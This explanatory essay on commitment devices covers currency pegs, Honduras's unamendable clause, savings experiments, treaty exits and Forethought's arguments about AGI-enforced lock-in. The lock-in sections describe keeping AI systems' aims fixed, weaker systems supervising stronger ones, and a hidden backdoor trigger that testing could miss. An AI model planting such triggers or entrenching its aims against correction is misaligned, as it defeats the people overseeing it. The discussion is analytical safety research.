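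Argentina entered a recession in 1998. In January 1999 Brazil, a major trading partner, let its currency fall, which made Argentine goods expensive by comparison. Argentina could not devalue its currency in response without breaking its promise.

A country can get stuck with a fixed rate even when leaving would have been better in the long run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it loses 3 a year by keeping the rate and would lose 20 once by leaving. A government with four years left in office would lose 12 by staying, less than the 20 from leaving, so it stays. The next government makes the same choice. After seven years the country has lost more than it would have by leaving at the start, and the loss from leaving may have grown in the meantime.

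Argentina's fixed rate ended with a run on the banks. In December 2001 the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. Dozens of people died in the unrest that followed, President Fernando de la Rúa resigned, and the country defaulted on its debt. In January 2002 Congress abandoned the one-to-one rate. By the middle of that year a dollar cost more than 3.5 pesos, and the economy shrank by about 11% over the full year. Economists disagree about how much of the crisis was due to the fixed rate and how much to government borrowing.

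Congress had made the commitment, so it could end it, but it could not repeal Argentina's investment treaties alone. Foreign investors in gas and water companies had relied on promises of tariffs in dollars. Their treaty rights outlasted the policy that had attracted them, and they brought claims under the treaties. In 2005 a tribunal awarded one of them, CMS, $133 million.

### A clause that nobody could amend

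A constitution binds people who had no part in writing it, but they can usually amend it. The 1982 constitution of Honduras limited presidents to a single term and prohibited any change to that rule. Any official who broke the rule or proposed reforming it would lose office at once and be barred from public office for ten years.

In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya tried to hold a poll on whether to call an assembly to write a new constitution. Soldiers seized him and flew him to Costa Rica. Some defenders of his removal argued that he had forfeited his office under the clause. He denied that he wanted another term, and the United Nations General Assembly condemned the removal as a coup.

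The ban ended six years later without an amendment to its text, which dated from 1982. In 2015 the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court ruled that the ban could not apply because it violated basic political rights. In 2012 Congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, had replaced four of the chamber's five judges. Hernández was president of Honduras by the time of the ruling, and he won a second term in 2017.

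### How AI could preserve an institution's aims

If a constitution's drafters could rule on every later dispute, new judges could not reinterpret it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could make something close to this possible. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. An institution with AGI could then pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, according to the paper. This would be a case of lock-in, an event after which some feature of the future becomes much harder to change. The paper argues that this would be feasible, but says little about how likely anyone is to do it.

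The first step is to store the aims without losing anything. A written rule leaves later readers to decide what it means, but an institution could store an AI system that understands the rule and can apply it to new cases. The institution would keep copies in many places and use error correction, which compares the copies and repairs any that differ from the rest.

A simplified calculation shows how well this works. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of changing each year, independently of the others, and the institution restores the majority version at the end of each year. With three copies, the chance that most of them change in the same year is about 3 in 10,000. With 15 copies, the chance of a majority changing in the same year even once in a million years is less than one in a million.

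However, perfect storage doesn't prevent drift, a gradual change in the aims themselves. An AI system has to learn in order to act competently, and what it learns might change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- For an important decision, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original system and tells it only what it needs to know to judge the case.
- It briefs several copies differently, with the arguments in a different order, and lets them compare their conclusions.
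- It regularly resets the systems that do routine work to a version it has already tested.
- Systems that have learned little supervise those that have learned more, and can stop them from doing anything catastrophic.

In his later essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that copies and checks of this kind could keep an AI-enforced constitution or treaty in force indefinitely. Reloading the original system to check its successors would be like summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

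Those who want lock-in would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes rulers who can secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power falls along the way. If that risk stays at 10% per stage, the rulers have only about a 35% chance of lasting ten stages, or about 10,000 years. If it starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the chance is about 81%.

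He also describes ways to prevent regret. People may one day be able to alter their own beliefs precisely, so a zealot could make himself unable to doubt his religion. Rulers could design new AI systems, and perhaps children, to approve of the regime. Kavka's leader, who tries to make herself vengeful so that she can threaten retaliation, would have a far more reliable method than a re-education programme. Such a commitment could last without anyone having to suppress opposition, because nobody would want to end it.

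### What the argument depends on

The institution needs AI systems that really have the intended aims, and it must be able to withstand any outside force. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not solved the alignment problem, the problem of giving AI systems the intended aims, but they think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. Systems of roughly human ability would be enough, and a dominant institution could ban more capable but less reliable ones, so it could use slow and expensive checks.

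They consider their arguments about storage and outside disruption solid, but are less sure of those about alignment and drift. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

Natural disasters seem manageable. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have about a 37% chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years. An institution run by AI could do better because it would not need crops and could use nuclear power to survive years of darkness after an asteroid impact.

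#### Rivals

Powerful rivals are a greater threat. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky argues that technology could remove many of the causes of past change, such as ageing, generational turnover, and rulers' limited control over their societies. He is less sure that it would remove competition between societies. That competition might end if one power gained an overwhelming lead, if the great powers divided up territory and kept to the division, or if defence became much easier than attack.

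The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone would gain such a lead. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that immortality doesn't bring dominance, since many immortal beings could compete. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would probably meet alien rivals in about a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues also make an exception for aliens, and in their argument about rivals they assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance.

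Most treaties would not meet this condition. If A and B bind themselves to an AI enforcer but C remains as strong as they are, C may be able to destroy the enforcer. An agreement that included every major power would have no such rival on Earth, so the agreement and any mistakes in it could last much longer.

#### Misreadings and unforeseen cases

Hanson also objects that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software can last forever too, but it "consistently rots". The precautions against drift partly address this objection. Firms have to replace their staff with people who have their own aims, whereas an institution run by AI could keep restarting the same system. But software can also fail because the world around it has changed, and restarting a perfect copy would not prevent that.

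Suppose an AI enforcer has to decide whether A and B's embargo still applies after C has joined a federation with five other states. The original system has no information about the federation, so someone has to brief it, and its answer may depend on the briefing. Finnveden and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the system that received different briefings. If the copies' answers still differed, a cautious institution could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic and avoid the question in future.

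An institution that feared drift enough could go further and halt philosophy, or even all technological and social change, to prevent unfamiliar cases from arising. The losses would be enormous, and a society that stopped developing technology too early might not leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. But because such stagnation is possible, unforeseen cases don't guarantee that the commitment will end.

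Misreading the treaty doesn't necessarily release the parties either. If the enforcer wrongly decides that the embargo covers all six members of the federation, A and B are still bound, but to terms they never agreed to.

#### Sabotage and flaws in the first design

Error correction works because accidents rarely damage most copies in the same way. It doesn't protect against a saboteur who changes the system before anyone copies it, because every copy then contains the change.

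Testing could miss a hidden trigger. For example, a system could behave perfectly until someone shows it two secret numbers whose product is a particular very large number. The system can check the answer with one multiplication, but testers who don't know the two numbers have no practical way to find them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever it receives an input that nobody could have tested, or examining its internal workings for such a trigger. They think institutions willing to pay for it could probably develop AGI that is transparent enough to examine.

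An honest mistake in the first design may be even harder to remove, because the system would appear to be following its instructions. Suppose A and B instruct their machine to treat any armed ship from C within 20 kilometres of the island as a seizure, and nobody notices that C's coastguard has a base 15 kilometres away. The machine imposes the embargo on the first day. Its copies all reach the same result, its supervisors find no drift, and the original system confirms that the machine applied the rule correctly. All three countries want the embargo to end, but A and B can correct the rule only if they built in a way to do so before switching the machine on.

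## Exits, delays and expiry dates

A and B could have avoided this by giving the machine an exit, such as an order that both governments can sign to end the embargo. But every exit that lets the parties leave a commitment they regret also gives others, such as C, a reason to doubt that commitment.

The same trade-off arises when a person wants to bind her later self. Economists have modelled this case in detail and tested it in experiments.

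### Self-control and bad months

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, model a person who knows that she will be tempted to overspend, but also that she will sometimes really need the money. In a version with simple numbers, she has 100 each month to divide between spending, *c*, and savings, *k*. When she plans ahead, she wants to maximise

*θ* ln *c* + ln *k*.

*θ* measures how badly she needs money that month, and the logarithms mean that an extra unit is worth less to her the more she already has. When the month arrives, she maximises *θ* ln *c* + *β* ln *k* instead, where *β* is at most 1 and a lower *β* means a stronger temptation to spend.

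Suppose *θ* is 2/3 in an ordinary month and 3/2 in a bad one, and six months in ten are ordinary. She then plans to save 60 in an ordinary month and 40 in a bad one. A bank could hold her to this plan if it could tell the two apart, but only she knows which kind of month it is. So she can only limit her options beforehand and leave the choice among them to her later self.

| Temptation | What she saves with no limits (ordinary month, bad month) | Best set of options |
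|---|---|---|
| Mild (*β* = 0.8) | 55, 35 | Save 60 or 40 |
| Moderate (*β* = 0.5) | 43, 25 | Save about 53 or 33 |
| Strong (*β* = 0.4) | 38, 21 | Save 50 |

With mild temptation, she can limit herself to the two amounts in her plan. In an ordinary month she would like to save 55, but she chooses 60 if the only alternative is 40. With moderate temptation, she would choose 40 over 60 even in an ordinary month, so the best pair of options lets her spend more than she planned in both kinds of month. With strong temptation, a workable pair would allow so much spending that a single amount is better. A minimum of 50 is then enough, because she never wants to save more.

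In this two-state case, a single amount is best when *β* is at most the ratio of the two values of *θ*, here 4/9. If her needs varied more, the ratio would be lower, and she would give up all flexibility only if the temptation were stronger.

When her need can take many levels, Amador and colleagues found that the best device always includes a minimum level of savings. Without one, her later self would sometimes spend more than her earlier self would want even in the worst possible month, so allowing that much spending has no benefit. They also give a condition on how her needs vary under which she requires no other rule. The same reasoning could justify a cap on public spending if citizens value that spending but their government values it more. Halac and Yared extend the analysis to governments whose economic shocks last for several periods.

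An exit can also have a price. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, use the same model to show that the best contract can include a penalty for early withdrawal. Paying the penalty wastes money, but it lets the saver get at her savings when she needs them badly enough.

### Three experiments in the Philippines

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank that offered 710 randomly chosen clients a locked savings account. Clients picked a date or a target amount and couldn't withdraw money until they reached it. The account paid no extra interest. The bank made exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but required proof, such as a hospital bill. Exits like these do little to weaken self-control, because a client who is only tempted to spend doesn't have that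 proof. Nobody used these exits in the first six months.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a stricter contract, which the same bank offered to 781 smokers. Those who signed up paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned their money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) worked with another bank and 913 people on low incomes. The bank offered half of them a savings plan with fixed instalments every week or two. They chose their own penalty for abandoning the plan, and the penalty would also go to charity.

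| Experiment | Accepted the offer | Average effect of the offer | Did not follow through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues | 28% | Savings rose by 411 pesos (about $8) after a year, some 80% of the starting balance | Half made no deposit after the first |
| Giné and colleagues | 11% | People were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass a nicotine test after a year | 66% failed the six-month test and lost their deposits |
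| John | 27% | Savings rose by 429 pesos (about $10) by the date of the client's goal | 55% defaulted and lost 150 to 300 pesos |

The effects in the table are averages over everyone who received the offer, compared with a control group. In the first experiment, the bank also visited a third group to encourage saving but did not offer them the locked account. Ashraf and colleagues could not show that the account raised average savings more than these visits did, though it made people more likely to save something extra.

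Few of the clients who chose a date seem to have regretted it. In the first year 110 of their accounts reached the date, and the owners of all but one left the money in. Only six of the 62 clients who chose a target amount reached it within a year, and the others could not withdraw their savings except in an emergency.

The smoking contract's effect outlasted the commitment. The bank had returned or donated the deposits long before the surprise test at one year, so nobody had money at stake. However, in the largest wave of the experiment, the bank tested only about 61% of the smokers who had been offered the contract. Giné and colleagues got similar results under several assumptions about the people they missed.

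John thinks that many of her clients chose penalties too low to hold them. Suppose abandoning the plan is worth 200 pesos to a client when an instalment is due. A penalty of 250 would keep her saving, but with a penalty of 150 she would abandon the plan and lose the 150, leaving her worse off than with no penalty. More than half of the defaults came immediately after the client opened the account, which is hard to explain by bad luck. People who were more aware of their own temptation were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

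### How states leave treaties

A government that signs a treaty also has to allow for needs it can't foresee. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), every treaty in force binds its parties, and a party can leave only as the treaty or the Convention allows. If all the parties agree, they can amend the treaty or, under Article 54, end it at any time. If they gave an outside state a right they meant to be permanent, they also need that state's consent to revoke it, as A and B needed the islanders' consent.

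A party that wants to withdraw from a treaty on its own usually relies on the treaty's exit clause. If there isn't one, the presumption under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is that the party can't withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A party withdrawing on either ground must give at least a year's notice.

Article 62 lets a party leave because circumstances have changed, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. A state can't use this rule to leave a treaty that sets a boundary, or if it caused the change by breaking the treaty.

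Hungary tested these conditions when it tried to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. It argued that communism had fallen, that the project had become less profitable and that environmental science had advanced. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that these changes were not radical enough to end the treaty, and that it was still in force even though both sides had broken it.

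Exit clauses are widespread in treaties, according to *Exiting Treaties* (2005) by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer. His *Terminating Treaties* (2011) describes them as tools for managing risk. A government is more willing to sign when it knows it can leave if the treaty turns out badly. But exit clauses also make it easier to leave for bad reasons, so the law and the treaties themselves restrict withdrawal. Helfer's *Exiting Custom* (2010) lists duties to act in good faith and to give reasonable notice. A state also remains responsible for any violations it committed before leaving.

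Even a legal withdrawal can hurt the state that leaves. Schmidt, a political scientist, studied all the treaties registered with the United Nations and found that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. States outside the treaty don't react this way, so the damage seems to come more from the members' own experience than from a general loss of reputation.

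A notice period can allow time for negotiation, but it can't make a country stay in a treaty. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, but after talks with the United States it suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and argued that only one more day had to pass. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

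The same treaty originally required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos cited the treaty as an example of states limiting an agreement's length when they don't yet know who will benefit most from it.

### Why an escape clause needs a price

A treaty can also let a party suspend its duties for a while without leaving. Since 1947, the main rules of world trade have allowed a government to restrict imports temporarily if a sudden increase in them is seriously injuring a domestic industry.

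In 2001 the political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued that an escape clause can make an agreement last longer, as long as using it carries a penalty. Suppose the future benefits of a trade treaty are worth 8 to a government today. It would gain 2 by breaking the treaty and imposing a tariff in most years, but 20 in an occasional bad year when an important industry is failing. Without an escape clause, the government keeps the treaty in ordinary years but breaks it in the first bad one, because 20 is more than 8.

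Now suppose a clause lets it impose the tariff for a year and stay in the treaty if it pays the other members 5. In a bad year it gains 15 from the tariff after paying and keeps future benefits worth 8, for a total of 23, which is more than the 20 it would get by breaking the treaty. In an ordinary year it would lose 3 by using the clause, so it doesn't use it.

The price has to be between 2 and 8. At a price of 1, the government would use the clause every year, and the treaty would achieve little. At a price of 10, it would rather break the treaty in a bad year. John's clients faced a similar problem when choosing their penalties, and many seem to have set them below the ordinary temptation.

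### Exits from a machine-enforced agreement

A machine can apply an exit rule exactly, but its designers have to choose the rule in advance. The embargo shows how the main options compare. Suppose it lasts ten years, and each year C loses 0.8 while A and B lose 0.2 each. The totals are then the same as in the original game. The island is worth 3 to C, so the embargo deters C only if C expects it to last more than 3.75 years.

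A and B could therefore limit the embargo to five years. That would still deter C, and A and B would lose half as much if they ever had to impose it. It would also halve the damage if the machine mistook the coastguard for an invasion.

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but it can also weaken the treaty well before that date. If the treaty and any embargo under it end on the same day, C can gain by seizing the island with three years left, because it loses only 2.4 from the embargo, less than the island is worth. A and B can prevent this by making the embargo run for its full length from the day of the seizure, even if the treaty expires first. This resembles the rule that a state remains responsible for what it did before it left a treaty.

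A waiting period would let A and B cancel the embargo, but only after a delay. The boomerang protocol instead delays the moment when a commitment starts to bind. If C is sure that A and B will cancel at once, it expects to lose only 0.8 from a one-year wait, so it seizes the island anyway. The wait alone would deter C only if it were longer than 3.75 years.

Another option is to give keys to several people and require a certain number of them to approve a release. If the machine requires too many keys, a few losses make release impossible. If it requires too few, C can force a release by threatening a few people. The table assumes five key holders, each with a 10% chance of losing the key and, separately, a 20% chance of giving in to a threat from C.

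| Keys required | Chance that lost keys make release impossible | Chance that C can force a release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |

As in the original game, C seizes the island only if it thinks the chance of release is above 5/8 (62.5%). Requiring three keys would keep the chance well below that and deter C, as long as the holders don't release A and B merely because the embargo is expensive. The calculation also assumes that the holders' risks are independent. If they all live in the same city, one bomb could destroy every key and one army could capture every holder.

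The parties could also appoint an outside arbiter, a person or an AI system, to decide whether a request for release is genuine. The arbiter could free them from an obvious mistake, such as the rule about the coastguard, but refuse if they only wanted to save money. C then has to judge how strict the arbiter will be.

These designs differ most when C uses threats to end the embargo.

| Design | What C can achieve with threats |
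|---|---|
| Joint order by A and B | C can end the embargo at once if it frightens both governments into signing. |
| Limit on the stakes | C gains nothing, because the limit gives nobody the power to end the embargo early. |
| Expiry date | C can't bring the date forward. But if the treaty needs both governments to renew it, C has to frighten only one of them. |
| Waiting period | C has to keep up the threat for the whole period if A and B can withdraw their order. The delay does not help if C has occupied them. |
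| Several keys | C succeeds if it can reach enough of the holders. |
| Outside arbiter | C fails if the arbiter recognises the threat, but it may be able to threaten or deceive the arbiter too. |

Treaty law deals with coercion by looking at how a party came to consent. Under Article 52 of the Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. If C forced A and B to sign a new treaty that ended the embargo, that treaty would be void. A machine that checks only signatures can't apply this rule, because a forced signature looks the same as a willing one. It needs an arbiter or some other source of information about events outside it.

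### Agreements that are possible only early

If exits are unreliable, parties might try to avoid regret by waiting until they know more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that waiting would make some good agreements impossible. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but only if they agree to it before lightning strikes.

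The essay is about agreements made before or early in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would make technology advance extremely fast. In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a lead large enough to take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both value resources by order of magnitude, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Each would be as happy with a guaranteed 100 units as with an even chance of 10,000 or 1. If they agree to share equally, each gets 5,000.

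More generally, if one power's chance of winning is *p*, the race is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units, and it is worth 10^(4(1 − *p*)) to the other. Whatever remains of the 10,000 units is the surplus from a deal:

10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*)).

The surplus is 9,800 when the odds are even, about 6,000 when one side has a 90% chance, and only 879 at 99%. If the odds are even, new information is equally likely to help either side, but it shrinks the surplus either way. Forethought shows that the expected surplus shrinks over time from any starting odds. An equal split also stops being possible once either side has more than about a 92% chance, because that side would rather take the risk.

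Suppose the two powers sign, and it later becomes clear that the United States would have won. It now has 5,000 units instead of 10,000 and may well regret the deal. But signing was a mistake only if the original reasoning contained an error, such as misunderstanding the terms or undervaluing the resources. In the same way, a homeowner whose house never burns down wasn't wrong to buy insurance.

The argument depends on what the parties want and believe. If a power cared only about its average share, an even chance of 10,000 or 1 would be worth just over 5,000 to it, so it would gain nothing from an equal split. The parties must also roughly agree on the odds. If each were 95% sure of winning, each would demand more than 6,300 units, and no division could satisfy both.

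Individuals could make similar deals about how rich the future will be. In one of the essay's examples, Annie and Bob will each have either 100 units or 10, with equal probability. Annie cares only about her average, but Bob cares more about avoiding the worse outcome. He agrees to pay her 30 if they are rich, and she agrees to pay him 8 if they are poor. Her average rises from 55 to 66. Bob now has either 70 or 18, which is worth as much to him as a guaranteed 35.5, up from 31.6. People could also make deals that depend on the answer to a moral question, as judged by an AI system they choose in advance.

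### The case for waiting, and safeguards

The main argument for waiting is that people may agree to enormous commitments before they are wise enough to judge them. Societies bar children from signing long-term employment contracts for the same reason. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. After an intelligence explosion such mistakes could be worse, because people might no longer be able to work to earn back what they had lost.

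Another reason for caution is that, early in an intelligence explosion, the AI systems meant to enforce an agreement between two great powers would be untested. A shorter agreement would reduce this risk, and the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which provided for a review after 30 years, offers a precedent. But if one power were much stronger by the time the agreement came up for review, it could demand new terms, and the agreement would lose much of its value as insurance. Both powers might also race to strengthen their positions before the review.

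Forethought suggests several safeguards for private deals:

- People would have to pass a test to show that they understand what they are giving up.
- Nobody could stake more than a fixed share, such as 10%, of their eventual claim on future resources.
- A judge could later cancel a deal if one side had seriously misjudged it, given what people could have known at the time.
- The parties could name a future AI model in the deal and let it cancel the deal if it finds that they reasoned badly.

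The essay concedes that none of these is completely effective and that they would also block some good deals. It favours gradually allowing the most promising kinds of deal. It considers power-sharing between major states the most valuable kind, but also the hardest to achieve.

The last two safeguards let the parties commit now but leave part of the decision until later. GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe, surveys legal tools that do this, such as using a general standard instead of an exact rule, promising to renegotiate if certain things happen, or letting a third party settle disputes. The parties can also set limits on the later decision. Two powers might promise each other at least a third of all future resources and let a tribunal divide the rest.

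A later decision-maker has to tell a real mistake from regret, and the side that regrets the deal has an incentive to present its regret as a mistake. In the example of the two powers, suppose the stronger side always asks to cancel the deal, and the judge wrongly agrees one time in five. The deal is then worth about as much to each power at signing as a guaranteed 2,300 units, instead of 5,000. The exit removes more than half of the deal's value, but the deal is still worth far more than the 100 units they could expect from the race.
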